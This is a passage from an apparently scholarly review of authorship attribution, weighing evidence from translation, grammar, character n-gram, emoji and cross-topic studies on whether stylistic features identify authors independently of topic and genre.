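Grieve's account becomes very hard to disprove if every difference between people in the same situation counts as a difference of register. Grieve could say of Barlow's press secretaries, for instance, that each had developed a slightly different way of doing the same job. The account is easier to test if it implies that distinctive features will come in groups that serve some purpose, as past tense and third-person pronouns do. Some distinctive features don't fit that prediction. Moore used "which" in clauses like "the book which she wrote" 66 times and Hague only 9 times, and Grieve suggests that this may be a difference of dialect. Hamilton's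 preference for "upon" doesn't fit either, since "upon" is no more useful than "on" for telling a story or making an argument.

Grieve doesn't deny that such personal preferences exist. The disagreement is about how much of attribution's success they explain, and two columnists are too few to settle it. Grieve recommends studying how register varies within individual authors' work, which would show whether Moore's writing is still recognizably his when he isn't telling stories.

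### Translated novels

In a translated novel, the original author decides what to say and the translator chooses the words. Rybicki (2012), in *The great mystery of the (almost) invisible translator*, applied Delta to several collections of literary translations and found that it usually identified the original author instead of the translator, except in a few translations whose translators had changed a lot. If style were the choice of wording for a given content, the style of a translation should be mostly the translator's.

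Rybicki's *Stylometryczna niewidzialność tłumacza* ("The translator's stylometric invisibility", 2013) compared classic English and French novels with their translations. Rybicki removed personal pronouns and used only words that occurred in every text in a collection, which excluded characters' names and most vocabulary specific to one book. A program arranged the texts in a tree, with the most similar ones on neighbouring branches. The French versions of the Brontë sisters' novels were grouped together despite having four different translators. Charles Romey and A. Rolet translated both Charlotte Brontë's *Shirley* and Anne Brontë's *Agnes Grey*, but their *Shirley* was closer to another translator's version of Charlotte's *Jane Eyre* than to their *Agnes Grey*.

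This is surprising because common words don't correspond neatly across languages. Polish has no equivalent of "the" or "a", and English has none for the very common Polish word "się". The author's signal was weakest in Polish translations of French novels. Balzac and Proust appeared side by side there when Tadeusz Boy-Żeleński had translated both, and his own essays and memoirs joined the same group. So a translator's style can be detectable, although the effect was this clear in only one case.

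A stricter experiment used English translations of Chekhov, Dostoevsky, Gogol, Tolstoy and Turgenev. In *The Invisible Translator Revisited*, Hoover trained two classifiers on some of each author's works and tested them on other works by the same author, translated by different people. The classifiers identified the original author correctly in 85.8% and 87.6% of attempts. The 880 attempts tested each of 44 texts with 20 lengths of word list, so they represent far fewer than 880 independent cases. Still, guessing among the five authors would be right about 20% of the time.

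Hoover then trained classifiers on Constance Garnett's translations of Tolstoy and Richard Pevear and Larissa Volokhonsky's translations of Dostoevsky, to test whether the classifiers could identify the translators of works by other Russian authors. They succeeded in 81.2% and 93.9% of attempts. Garnett favoured "till" and "upon", while Pevear and Volokhonsky favoured "until" and contractions such as "didn't". These are the ordinary differences of wording that dualists call style, but their signal was weaker than the original author's.

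Subject matter could carry that signal through a translation. Hoover used up to 2,000 words, which must include many nouns and verbs. Even the 100 most common words in Rybicki's English novels include "sir", "miss" and "dear", which depend on the society that a novel portrays. Register could also carry the signal. Translators normally keep a conversation as a conversation and a description as a description, so they preserve much of what influences grammar in Biber's theory. A translator may also follow the author's sentences closely. If Chekhov strings clauses together with a word that means "and", most English versions will contain a lot of "and", so a formal habit of his will have survived even though somebody else chose every English word.

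The experiments don't show how much each of these three factors contributes, and Rybicki admits he has no theory of why the method works. All three would also explain why the author's signal fades in highly adaptive translations. The findings are still awkward for simple dualism, because they imply that rates of common words depend heavily on something other than the final choice of wording. They also give strict monism little support, because if changing every word created a wholly new work, it would be odd for Charlotte Brontë to remain so recognisable in French translation.

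### A grammar that belongs to one person

Nini agrees with Grieve that people who write "of" more often than others don't do so because they like the word. But Nini's explanation starts from the writer's memory instead of their purpose. People store many pieces of language ready-made, and Nini calls anything a person can produce automatically a unit. A unit can be a word, a phrase such as "I don't know if", or a pattern with gaps in it. A person's grammar is the set of units they have at a given time, so two people who speak the same language have overlapping but different grammars.

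Nini illustrates the consequences with two invented writers. The first has the units "rather than", "sort of", "try to" and "half" followed directly by a noun. The second has "instead of", "kind of", "try and" and "half of". If they use each of their units once, the first writes "of" once and the second writes it three times. The count of "of" would help to tell them apart, but only because it indirectly reflects which phrases each writer knows best. On this theory, function-word counts are a rough statistical summary of a person's grammar. Nini draws from it the testable prediction that methods that compare the units themselves should work at least as well as methods that count words.

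This theory is a good reply to the claim that only register could explain differences in common words. Somebody who writes "try and" can do so in a recipe or a political column, and the subject probably makes little difference. It also explains how an author could remain recognisable even if they use no single word at a fixed rate.

However, Nini doesn't conclude that each person has one permanent style. Using a unit strengthens it in memory and neglect weakens it, so a grammar changes throughout life. If $G_A^t$ is person $A$'s grammar at time $t$, Nini defines that person's idiolect, or individual language, as the whole series:

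$$I_A=(G_A^1,G_A^2,\ldots,G_A^n)$$

A comparison with fingerprints is therefore reasonable only for texts written around the same time, and the theory doesn't specify how far apart they can be. Repetition can also strengthen the link between a unit and a context. "Please find attached" may come automatically to someone writing an email but never occur to them in a love letter. So a grammar can be personal even if parts of it appear only in certain situations, and Nini's theory is compatible with much of what Grieve describes.

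### Topic-independence depends on the method

Wang doesn't choose between these explanations, and all of them are compatible with Wang's view that no feature is in itself independent of topic. Much can also depend on the encoding, which is how the analyst turns a feature into a number. Suppose that Dana prefers "which" to "that" in relative clauses ("the film which I saw") and Ben prefers "that". Dana then writes a terse recipe with few relative clauses of any kind.

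| Text | "which" per 1,000 words | "that" in relative clauses per 1,000 words | Share of "which" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's known writing | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Ben's known writing | 4 | 12 | 25% |
| Dana's terse recipe | 3 | 1 | 75% |

If the program uses the rate of "which", the recipe is closer to Ben's writing (a gap of 1) than to Dana's (a gap of 6). If it uses the share, the recipe matches Dana's exactly. Whether "which" is independent of topic therefore depends on what the analyst divides the count by. Labov's method requires a measure like the share, but the share isn't always better. One relative clause with "that" and three with "which" are very little evidence, and in many sentences only one of the two words is possible.

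Wang recounts how Mollin (2009) searched a three-million-word corpus for word combinations typical of Tony Blair. Most of the combinations that looked personal turned out to be typical of the register. To find the real "Blairisms", Mollin had to check whether Blair preferred a combination to its synonyms and whether it was simply normal in that kind of speech.

Wang's position is easy to accept, partly because it is cautious. It casts doubt on blanket claims about function words or character n-grams and explains why two careful experiments with the same word list can disagree, but it doesn't predict which combinations of features and methods will work when the topic changes.

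### What evidence can decide

The dispute is partly about facts and partly about definitions. If Moore tells anecdotes in everything he writes, one critic can call this his style and another can call it a habit of choosing a certain kind of content, and no experiment will show which is right.

The features that identify authors may be mostly arbitrary preferences, such as "till" over "until", or mostly words whose rates depend on a text's purpose and subject. Experiments can compare the two by measuring how much each feature varies between authors and within one author's work.

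Transfer to another kind of writing is a more demanding test, because a habit that distinguishes two authors in one kind may disappear in another. Hague and Moore have written biographies as well as columns, and a biographer has to tell a story. If Grieve's explanation is right, the gap between their use of past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns should be much smaller in those books, while a personal preference for "which" should remain.

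Another possible test is to hide the subject words and see whether a program still recognises the authors. The separation view predicts that it would, but that result wouldn't refute the register account, since "was", "he" and "will" would still be visible. Rewording the texts would be a better test, if the message really stayed the same.

A network trained to identify authors may produce a representation that contains little information about content, or it may identify authors partly by what they say. Researchers who find content in the representation can remove it and check whether the rest still identifies authors.

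## Which features identify the author rather than the topic

A researcher needs texts by several people on the same topics to learn which features belong to the author. Such collections are rare because most columnists and bloggers specialise. In 2007, Mikros and Argiri built a small one for *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution* from 200 articles by two Greek newspaper writers, Pantelis Boukalas and Dimitris Maronitis, with 50 on culture and 50 on politics from each.

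### Two Greek columnists

Mikros and Argiri measured 68 features that attribution researchers usually treat as independent of topic, including the ten most frequent function words, the frequency of each letter, and word and sentence lengths. They then ran a two-way analysis of variance on each feature, which compares the differences between groups of articles with the variation inside each group. The test can detect an effect of author, an effect of topic, or an interaction, where the gap between the authors depends on the topic.

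Four of the ten function words varied significantly with topic: "na" ("to"), "tha" ("will"), "den" ("not") and "oti" ("that"). This is a problem for attribution because only five of the ten words distinguished the two authors, and these four were among them. Only the fifth, "kai" ("and"), differed between the authors without also varying with topic. Grieve's account of register offers a plausible reason for the variation with topic, since a political column is more likely than a book review to discuss what a government will or will not do.

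Sentence length illustrates an interaction. Boukalas wrote longer sentences than Maronitis about culture but shorter ones about politics. These invented figures follow the same pattern:

| Average words per sentence | Culture | Politics | Both topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boukalas | 30 | 25 | 27.5 |
| Maronitis | 22 | 27 | 24.5 |
| Both authors | 26 | 26 | 26 |

Topic affects sentence length, although the bottom row alone shows no difference. A program that had learned from culture articles to associate long sentences with Boukalas would attribute the political articles to the wrong author.

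With 68 features and three tests of each, about ten results would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so a single borderline result is weak evidence. The function-word result is more reliable, because the topic effects for all four words had p-values of about 0.01 or less. Some of the apparent effect of topic on the vocabulary measures may be an effect of text length. Boukalas's culture articles averaged 822 words and the political ones 431, and the share of words that a text uses only once tends to fall as the text gets longer.

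Mikros and Argiri next trained one classifier to find the combination of features that best separated the two authors, and another to do the same for the two topics. The first classified 96% of articles correctly and the second 79.5%, although neither used any content words. They repeated this with only the 22 features that had distinguished the authors and shown no significant effect of topic or interaction between author and topic. Topic accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing, while author accuracy fell only to 93%.

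This is good evidence that the features of these articles carried information about the author that was not also about the topic. However, Mikros and Argiri chose the 22 features using the same 200 articles they tested them on, so topic classification was almost bound to fail. The author classifier was also trained on both writers' articles on both topics, so it was never tested on identifying either man's writing on a new topic.

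Going by the published results, the surviving features were 15 letter frequencies, the shares of words of five particular lengths, the ratio of content words to function words, and the word "kai". Writers don't habitually prefer a letter such as beta, so the letter frequencies must be indirect evidence of something else. One of the 15 is for the form of sigma that Greek uses only at the end of a word, which probably reflects grammatical endings. Others may depend on vocabulary. Twelve of the 32 letters varied with topic or showed an interaction, perhaps because the terms for a subject tend to begin with certain consonants. Mikros and Argiri warn that a new topic could change these relationships unpredictably, so features that don't vary between culture and politics may still vary between culture and sport.

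### Ten kinds of character trigram

Character n-grams identify authors well, but it is hard to say why, because the same few characters can come from very different words. The trigram "isa" reflects British spelling in "organisation" but the topic in "disaster". A program that counts "isa" counts both uses together.

In *Not All Character N-grams Are Created Equal*, Sapkota, Bethard and colleagues (2015) divided character trigrams into ten categories according to their position in a word and whether they include punctuation. They trained a separate program on each category, using corporate news by 50 Reuters journalists, where guessing would be right 2% of the time, and opinion articles by 13 *Guardian* writers, where it would be right about 8% of the time. For the *Guardian* articles, they trained the programs on one topic, such as politics, and tested them on another, such as society.

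The examples in this table come from the invented sentence "She was baking the bread, a rye loaf." A raised dot marks a space, and the last two columns give accuracy.

| Category | Example | Reuters, one domain | *Guardian*, across topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a longer word | bak | 61.9% | 41.6% |
| End of a longer word | ing | 59.6% | 36.7% |
| Space, then start of a word | ·ba | 57.0% | 41.9% |
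| End of a word, then space | ng· | 51.0% | 38.1% |
| Whole word | the | 35.4% | 38.1% |
| Middle of a word | aki | 61.0% | 37.8% |
| Across two words | g·t | 51.2% | 32.2% |
| Punctuation first | ,·a | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| Punctuation in the middle | d,· | 12.4% | 46.1% |
| Punctuation last | ad, | 36.5% | 37.3% |

Trigrams with punctuation in the middle ranked last on the Reuters articles and first on the *Guardian* ones. Trigrams from the middle of a word fell from a close second on Reuters to seventh on the *Guardian*. Trigrams from the beginning of a word did well on both. Sapkota and colleagues suggest that the middles of words do well when each journalist has favourite subjects, and that punctuation habits persist when the subject changes. The first suggestion is plausible, since journalists at a news agency often cover a fixed beat.

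However, the Reuters and *Guardian* articles differ in more than topic. A news agency edits its reports to a house style, while opinion writers may have more freedom to use dashes and semicolons. Sapkota and colleagues also removed quotations from the Reuters articles, along with the punctuation in them. The reversal would be more convincing if they had compared the same *Guardian* writers within and across topics. Wang reports that Darmon and colleagues (2021) distinguished authors by their sequences of punctuation marks alone, with every word removed, but could not tell how much of the difference was due to editors.

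A trigram's position in a word adds information that ordinary trigram counts lose. All 13 *Guardian* writers often used "sti" in the middle of words such as "existing" and "justice", but only six often used it at the start of words such as "still". The trigram helped distinguish the writers only when the two positions were counted separately.

Sapkota and colleagues then discarded the three word categories (whole words, middles of words, and trigrams across two words) and kept the others. Accuracy on the *Guardian* articles rose slightly, from 55.6% to 57.0%, with about a third fewer features. On the Reuters articles it barely changed, even though the middles of words had done so well there. The remaining trigrams still contained some subject matter. Removing the "aki" in "baking", for example, leaves the "bak", which is just as suggestive of bread. That overlap probably explains why discarding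 the word categories did so little harm.

Rarity also helps identify trigrams that depend on the topic. Wang reports that Markov and colleagues (2018) used the same kinds of trigram on the *Guardian* articles but kept only those that occurred at least 200 times. This left 341 features, about 12% of the number left by a threshold of five. Accuracy across topics rose from 64.3% to 73.2%. A trigram from a grammatical ending can easily reach 200 occurrences, while one that occurs mainly in "parliament" is less likely to.

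### Which errors come from the topic

In Altakrori and colleagues' topic confusion task, two groups of *Guardian* writers swap topics between training and testing. If a model attributes a text to someone from the other group, the topic probably caused the error.

Each run used 12 writers in two groups of six, and Altakrori and colleagues tried 100 random arrangements of writers and topics. Each article has 11 possible wrong answers, and six of them are writers in the other group. If topic had no influence, about 55% of the errors should therefore name a writer in the other group. The fifth column below compares the actual percentage with that figure.

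| Features | Correct after the swap | Wrong, same group | Wrong, other group | Share of errors in other group | Correct in an ordinary cross-topic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 371 stylometric features | 63.1% | 15.7% | 21.2% | 57% | 61.2% |
| Part-of-speech n-grams | 72.0% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 59% | 71.0% |
| Both of the above | 79.6% | 8.4% | 12.1% | 59% | 79.2% |
| Character n-grams | 70.1% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 77% | 77.3% |
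| Word n-grams | 62.5% | 7.9% | 29.6% | 79% | 77.7% |
| BERT with a classifier | 33.1% | 19.9% | 47.0% | 70% | 37.5% |
| BERT, one model per author | 51.6% | 8.2% | 40.2% | 83% | 67.3% |
| RoBERTa, one model per author | 57.8% | 7.1% | 35.1% | 83% | 70.8% |

A part-of-speech n-gram is a run of grammatical labels. "She baked the bread" and "She watched the film" both become pronoun, verb, determiner, noun, so a program given only the labels cannot learn that one writer likes baking. Its errors fell in the other group only slightly more often than they would if topic had no influence. The same is true of the stylometric features, which included 277 function words, punctuation marks, and letter and word-length counts. The program made many errors with these features, but mostly because it could not tell similar writers apart.

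Word n-grams, by contrast, distinguished writers within a group better than part-of-speech n-grams did, but they often made the program choose the wrong group. They beat part-of-speech n-grams by 6.7 percentage points in the ordinary test, but after the swap they did 9.5 points worse. So even on the same newspaper's articles, the better feature depends on whether another candidate has written about the subject of the questioned text. This was also the difference between Dana's recipe and gardening post.

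BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019, trained to predict hidden words in large collections of text. Altakrori and colleagues either trained a small classifier on a model's internal vectors, leaving the model unchanged, or trained a separate model for each writer and chose the writer whose model best predicted the questioned text. Both methods did badly after the swap. In the ordinary test, a version of the second method that also used the unlabelled test articles scored 71.1% with BERT, almost the same as part-of-speech n-grams. After the swap it scored 52.1%, while part-of-speech n-grams scored 72.0%. An ordinary cross-topic test can therefore hide a large difference in how much two methods rely on topic.

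Altakrori and colleagues suggest that these models did badly because they give similar vectors to words such as "color" and "colour", even though the choice between them helps identify an author. That would explain why a model missed a spelling habit, but not why so many of its errors followed the topic. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned to represent meaning, and a text's subject is a large part of its meaning. The result provides little evidence about networks trained specifically to recognise authors.

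All these articles were newspaper opinion pieces, which limits the evidence for part-of-speech features, because genre also affects grammar. Replacing the words in "Slice the bread" with grammatical labels removes "bread" but still shows that the sentence starts with a verb, as instructions often do. If Dana's questioned text were a list of instructions and the known writing were reviews, part-of-speech n-grams could be misleading too.

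### Does grammar do better than words?

Grammar is an attractive place to look for style because a sentence about bread can have the same structure as one about roses. Raghavan, Kovashka and Mooney tested this in 2010 with a probabilistic context-free grammar for each author. Such a grammar is a list of rules for building sentences, with the probability that the author uses each one. One rule might build a noun phrase from a determiner and a noun ("the bread"), and another might add a relative clause ("the bread that I burnt"). The probability of a whole sentence structure is the product of the probabilities of its rules:

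$$P(\text{structure}\mid\text{author})=\prod_{r}P(r\mid\text{author})$$

Suppose Dana adds a relative clause to 10% of noun phrases and Ben to 2%. Each noun phrase with a relative clause favours Dana by 5 to 1. Each one without favours Ben by only 0.98 to 0.90, or about 1.1 to 1. The program attributes the text to the author whose grammar gives it the highest probability.

According to Wang, these grammars did about as well as a word-based classifier on four collections of news articles, where the authors wrote on shared topics. On a collection of poems with varied topics, the word-based classifier was right only 56.36% of the time, while the grammars and methods based on them scored between 78.18% and 87.27%. This advantage is large, and varied topics are the most important test of the view that style separates from content. But the result comes from one collection, and all three percentages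 are multiples of 1/55, which suggests that the test included only 55 poems. Poets may also reuse a verse form that shapes their sentences.

These grammars also carried content, because some of their rules contain words. A rule that turns "noun" into "flour", for example, depends on topic as much as a word count does. Björklund and Zechner (2016), in *Syntactic methods for topic-independent authorship attribution*, report that Feng, Banerjee and Choi questioned for this reason how much the grammatical structure had contributed.

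Björklund and Zechner avoided this problem by keeping only grammatical labels. They used a parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other. From "White mice eat green apples", it would record a plural noun as the subject of a verb, another as the object, and two adjectives that describe plural nouns. They compared these counts with counts of common words and punctuation marks in English novels written between 1880 and 1920 by 20 authors.

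One study treated each novel as its own topic. When every book had a different author, words did slightly better than grammar at matching two samples from the same book. Words also did better at distinguishing books by a single author, which tests sensitivity to the book rather than the writer. Grammar did better at matching different books by the same author. We would expect these results if grammar depended less on topic than words do.

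Björklund and Zechner report that the advantage was highly significant for samples of 10,000 to 100,000 words (p < 0.0001). However, their test treated 50 sample sizes as separate observations, though all of them came from the same novels, so the result is less certain than the p-value suggests. It is also weak evidence about short texts, since both methods performed close to chance on the smallest samples. Words did better on web posts and blogs, where Björklund and Zechner didn't separate author from topic.

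In *Cross-Topic Author Identification*, a later study of Swedish literature, Zechner did not find the same advantage. Zechner cut 481 books by 140 authors into 40,000-word pieces and compared the ten most common words with the ten most common parts of speech. Punctuation counted in both lists. This table gives the estimated accuracy with 100 candidates, where guessing would be right 1% of the time. It leaves out August Strindberg, whose 64 books would otherwise dominate the results.

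| Task | Words | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Find a piece of the same book among books by other authors | 67% | 53% |
| Find another book by the same author among books by other authors | 20% | 17% |
| Find a piece of the same book among other books by the same author | 11% | 7% |

Changing the book removed about 70% of the accuracy for words and 68% for parts of speech, so grammar had no meaningful advantage. Much of the accuracy in the first task therefore came from recognising the book rather than the author.

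Accuracy can fall this sharply while much of the author signal remains. Zechner estimated accuracy by taking two texts by one author and finding the fraction $f$ of different-author pairs that were further apart. The chance that the right text is closer than all 99 wrong ones is then $f^{99}$, which is 37% if $f$ is 0.99 but only 0.6% if $f$ is 0.95. A modest loss of similarity can therefore greatly reduce accuracy with 100 candidates, even though two texts by the same author are still much more alike than most other pairs.

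The two studies also measured grammar differently. One used ten totals, such as the number of nouns and adjectives, which contain much less information than the other's record of which words depend on which. The Swedish word list included "jag" ("I") and "han" ("he"), so a change of narrator would have affected it. Zechner defines topic as everything about a text that does not come from the author, including genre and level of formality. The study is therefore good evidence that simple grammatical counts vary from book to book, but it doesn't show that subject matter is the cause.

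Other results are also inconsistent. Wang notes that a syntactic model tested by Sundararajan and Woodard did worse than a character-based one on three of four tasks, while a newer model of individual grammar by Nini and colleagues (2026) performed best on 7 of 12 collections. The newer result supports Nini's theory that people differ in the constructions they know best. Overall, grammar seems useful when an author's vocabulary changes a lot and there is plenty of text to parse, but it has no reliable advantage when topics are similar.

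### Emoji and habitual mistakes

Some habits, such as emoji use, are less common than function words but less closely tied to a subject. Wang describes a study of 4,697 Reddit users by Etli and colleagues (2026), in which a program judged whether two pieces of writing had the same author. Twenty features based on emoji gave 78.7% accuracy, 27 traditional features gave 87.3%, and the two sets together gave 89.5%.

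The emoji features did better than the traditional ones when the program was trained on some Reddit communities and tested on others. Accuracy with the traditional features fell by 26.6 percentage points, while accuracy with the emoji features hardly changed. If the traditional features started at 87.3%, they ended at about 61%, well below the emoji features. This is a demanding test, because a different community usually means a different topic, audience and set of local customs. But it included only people who use emoji, on a single website. Some emoji also indicate a topic, such as a football or a slice of pizza, so counts of particular emoji could easily be less stable.

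Misspellings and grammatical mistakes are another habit that a writer can carry from one topic to another. Koppel and Schler (2003) studied 480 emails by 11 members of a discussion group. According to Wang, combining part-of-speech features with errors gave 71.8% accuracy, compared with 61.7% when they were combined with words. All the emails were about the same subject, so this shows that mistakes can identify people but not that they persist when the topic changes. Mistakes are also unreliable in short texts because a writer may not make any of their usual ones.

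### Using neighbouring passages to detect theme

The experiments described so far relied on someone to label the topics. In *Estimating the Influence of Sequentially Correlated Literary Properties in Textual Classification*, Yoffe, Dershowitz and colleagues (2025) tried to detect the influence of theme without labels. Their method relies on themes continuing from one passage to the next. If one passage of a novel describes a sea voyage, the next one probably does too.

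Suppose a document consists of six passages by Dana followed by six by Ben, and a program sorts the 12 passages into two groups without author labels. If it puts the first six in one group and the last six in the other, it may have separated them by style. But it would produce the same groups if it had sorted them only by scene and the scene happened to change after the sixth passage. With long runs of similar passages, a close match to the authors can easily be a coincidence.

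Yoffe and colleagues estimate how easily this could happen. They write the program's answer as a sequence of $m$ labels, each 0 or 1, and calculate how similar the labels are at each distance $\ell$. If $d_j$ is label $j$ minus the average label, the similarity is:

$$A_\ell=\frac{d_1d_{1+\ell}+d_2d_{2+\ell}+\cdots+d_{m-\ell}d_m}{m}$$

For neighbouring passages ($\ell=1$), the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 gives 0.125, while 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 gives −0.21. The researchers then generate 1,000 random sequences with a similar tendency to form runs. If fewer than 5% of these match the true authors as well as the program's answer does, runs alone are unlikely to explain the program's success.

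One study tested whether a program could separate mixed passages of well-known English fiction by author, using 50 pairs of texts by different authors and 55 pairs by the same author. The researchers mixed each pair's passages together in blocks, and the program sorted them by their most frequent words and short phrases, using several passage and phrase lengths. For all 50 different-author pairs, at least one combination of lengths gave a division that runs of consecutive passages could not explain, but this also happened for 29.1% of the same-author pairs. Across all combinations of lengths, the rates were 44.0% for different-author pairs and 7.9% for same-author pairs.

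The program's mistakes included separating *David Copperfield* from *Oliver Twist* very well, although Charles Dickens wrote both, and the test ruled out runs as the explanation. The books differed mainly in their first-person and third-person phrases, because David Copperfield narrates his own story. The choice of narrator doesn't change from scene to scene, so the test cannot show that it is a difference between books rather than between authors. The same is true of a subject that stays constant throughout a book. Passing this test is therefore evidence against a temporary theme, but not against every influence of content.

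The method's results also depend heavily on how the features are encoded. The figures above come from a weighting that reduces the importance of words found in most passages. When Yoffe and colleagues used z-scores for the same features, as Burrows's Delta does, all 55 same-author pairs appeared to differ for at least one combination of lengths. Most of the extra errors came from long phrases in short passages, where a phrase may occur once or not at all. Character n-grams were less affected because they recur often even in short passages. The experiment did not test punctuation, because Yoffe and colleagues removed it from every text.

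### How far to trust each feature

This table gives a judgement on each kind of feature and the conditions that the evidence covers.

| Feature | Supported conclusion | Conditions and main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Function words | Some identify authors, but others also reflect topic | Two Greek columnists, culture and politics; a change of narrator or purpose |
| Sentence length | Unreliable across topics | The same columnists; the gap between two authors can reverse |
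| Character n-grams | Strong overall, and better across topics without rare ones | English journalism; word stems name the subject |
| Punctuation | The best kind of trigram across topics | *Guardian* opinion articles; editors may change it |
| Part-of-speech n-grams | Little confusion between topic and author | *Guardian* opinion articles; untested there on another genre |
| Relations between words in a sentence | Better than common words across books by one author | Long English novels; no advantage on blogs and web posts |
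| Emoji | Stable across communities | Reddit users who use emoji |
| Word n-grams | Useful if no other candidate wrote about the questioned topic | *Guardian* opinion articles; very misleading after a topic swap |

No feature in the table is both independent of topic and sufficient to identify authors in every setting. Testing individual words and discarding the unstable ones, as Mosteller and Wallace did, is more reliable than assuming that any whole class of words is unaffected by topic. Their advice to collect known writing on varied subjects also matters, because an analyst who has only Dana's film reviews can't tell which of Dana's habits will change with the subject.

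The best results came from combining features with different weaknesses. When Altakrori and colleagues added part-of-speech n-grams and the 371 stylometric features to word n-grams, accuracy after the topic swap rose from 62.5% to 80.3%, and errors in the other group fell from 29.6% to 12.6%. Word n-grams were still useful, even though they had caused most of the topic errors when used alone. In the ordinary cross-topic test, the combination scored 83.3%, higher than word n-grams alone or the other two feature sets without them.

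## Whether authors stay recognisable when topic or genre changes

*Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples* (Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin, 2009) reports the experiment that tests the separation view most directly. Twenty-one American undergraduates gave their opinions on six topics, including the war in Iraq and the legalisation of marijuana, in six genres: emails, essays, blogs, chat, interviews and group discussions. The researchers transcribed the interviews and group discussions.

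Every student wrote about every topic in every genre, so the design is fully crossed. Detecting that a text is about Iraq therefore doesn't help a program identify its author. Researchers can also hold back one topic or genre for testing and still have plenty of known writing by each student.

Real collections are rarely like this. In *Author Attribution Evaluation with Novel Topic Cross-Validation*, Schein, Caver and colleagues tested a program on 18,862 *New York Times* articles by 15 writers on 23 topics. It was right 98% of the time on topics it had seen and 73% of the time on new ones, but they warn against comparing the two figures. A smaller set of articles by two critics shows why. Jennifer Dunning wrote 1,467 of the 1,473 articles about dance. Holding those articles back left 33 by Dunning and 1,494 by Stephen Holden for training, so the program could easily misattribute her dance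 articles even if her style never changed.

### Unseen topics and unseen genres

Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues counted 659 common words, most of them grammatical, and added 88 measures such as sentence length and the share of words about emotion. When they trained a classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, it identified the right student 94% of the time. When they held back a genre for testing instead, accuracy was 82%. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

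The 94% comes from favourable conditions. Each questioned text averaged about 3,700 words and combined everything a student had said about a topic in all six genres, so the known and questioned writing had the same mixture of genres.

Even in a crossed design, topic words can lower accuracy. With a shorter list of common words, the classifier averaged 87% on unseen topics. Adding just "catholic", "church", "marijuana", "marriage" and "school" reduced the average to 65%, and accuracy on the marijuana texts fell from 95% to 29%. Few of the training texts contained "marijuana", so the classifier associated the word with whoever had used it, and kept attributing texts to that person when everybody's texts contained the word. Removing "marijuana" from the list brought accuracy on that topic back to 90%.

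The average of 82% for unseen genres hides large differences, which depend on what else was in the known writing:

| Questioned genre | All five other genres | Other written genres only | Other spoken genres only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 86% | 81% | 10% |
| Essay | 90% | 86% | 29% |
| Blog | 81% | 86% | 24% |
| Chat | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| Interview | 100% | 29% | 48% |
| Discussion | 67% | 23% | 19% |

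Emails, essays and blogs were similar enough that the classifier, trained on any two of them plus chat, could recognise a student in the third. Speech and writing were too different for this. The classifier recognised students in all of the interviews when trained on both writing and a discussion, but in only 29% when trained on writing alone. Chat is written but behaved more like speech, perhaps because people type it quickly and expect an immediate reply. Each percentage is based on only 21 texts, so one student changes it by about 5 points, but that is far too little to explain the gap between 100% and 29%.

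Part of the benefit probably came from quantity, since students produced more words in interviews and discussions than in emails. But the distance between genres also mattered. With the shorter word list, training on one written genre and testing on another gave an average accuracy of 36%. When training used a single genre and testing crossed between speech and writing, average accuracy was close to guessing, at 9% from speech to writing and 6% from writing to speech.

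A change of genre usually also changes a text's purpose and audience, so if Grieve's register account is right, it should make authors harder to recognise than a change of topic does. The students' results fit this prediction, although the two tests also used different amounts of text.

### Known writing on several topics

In *Cross-Topic Authorship Attribution* (2014), Sapkota, Solorio and colleagues used the same students' texts but made the task much harder. They kept the genre constant and cut each text into five pieces of about 120 words. This table shows the accuracy of character trigrams.

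| Genre | Known writing on the same topic | On one other topic | On all five other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 39.2% | 27.6% | 57.5% |
| Essay | 30.9% | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| Email | 24.9% | 14.5% | 36.5% |
| Interview | 57.0% | 25.5% | 56.4% |
| Blog | 25.4% | 12.0% | 33.4% |
| Discussion | 40.7% | 25.3% | 49.9% |

Changing the topic reduced accuracy by between 30% and 57%, but when the known writing covered all five other topics, accuracy rose above its original level in every genre except interviews. A single change of topic reduced accuracy most when attribution relied on content words. On essays, their accuracy fell from 26.6% to 5.9%, barely better than guessing.

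Topic may account for only part of the loss. Each student produced only one text per topic in each genre, so the same-topic test must have compared pieces of the same essay or conversation. A program can recognise a conversation by details that have little to do with its topic or the speaker's usual style.

Because five topics also supply more text than one, Sapkota and colleagues repeated the comparison with four pieces of known writing per student, either all on one topic or each on a different topic. They tried four kinds of features in six genres, and mixing topics helped in all 24 cases. The largest gain was for character trigrams in interviews, from 18.8% to 26.4%. All but one of the other gains were under three percentage points. In chat, the trigrams gained less than one point, so most of their improvement from 27.6% to 57.5% in the first comparison must have come from having more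 text.

The four pieces on one topic also came from a single text, while the four on different topics came from four separate texts. The gain may therefore come as much from using texts written on different occasions as from varying the topic. Either way, it supports Mosteller and Wallace's advice to collect known writing from varied sources.

When Sapkota and colleagues rejoined the texts, as in the original experiment, character trigrams averaged 95% on unseen topics. So the same people discussing the same topics can appear almost perfectly recognisable or hard to recognise, depending mainly on how much text the program gets.

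Both studies use the same 21 students and the same prompts, so they are not independent replications. The *Guardian* articles provide separate support. With 13 writers, character trigrams scored 75.1% when the known writing was on the same topic, 45.9% when it was on one other topic, and 64.5% when it covered three other topics. Several of the studies of individual features also used this *Guardian* collection, so a large share of the evidence about topic comes from these 34 people.

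Neither collection supports the strictest version of the separation view, but both fit Mosteller and Wallace's more moderate one.

### When two authors exchange subjects

In *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues (2020) set up their study so that every topic pointed to a particular wrong author, which no topic did in the students' texts. They used fan fiction, in which amateur writers set new stories in an existing fictional world, or fandom.

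A test could swap topics between authors, as Altakrori and colleagues did. Dana's known stories could all be about Harry Potter and Ben's about Sherlock Holmes, while the stories the program has to attribute would be Dana's about Holmes and Ben's about Harry Potter. The drop in accuracy compared with a test without the swap measures how much the program had relied on the fandom.

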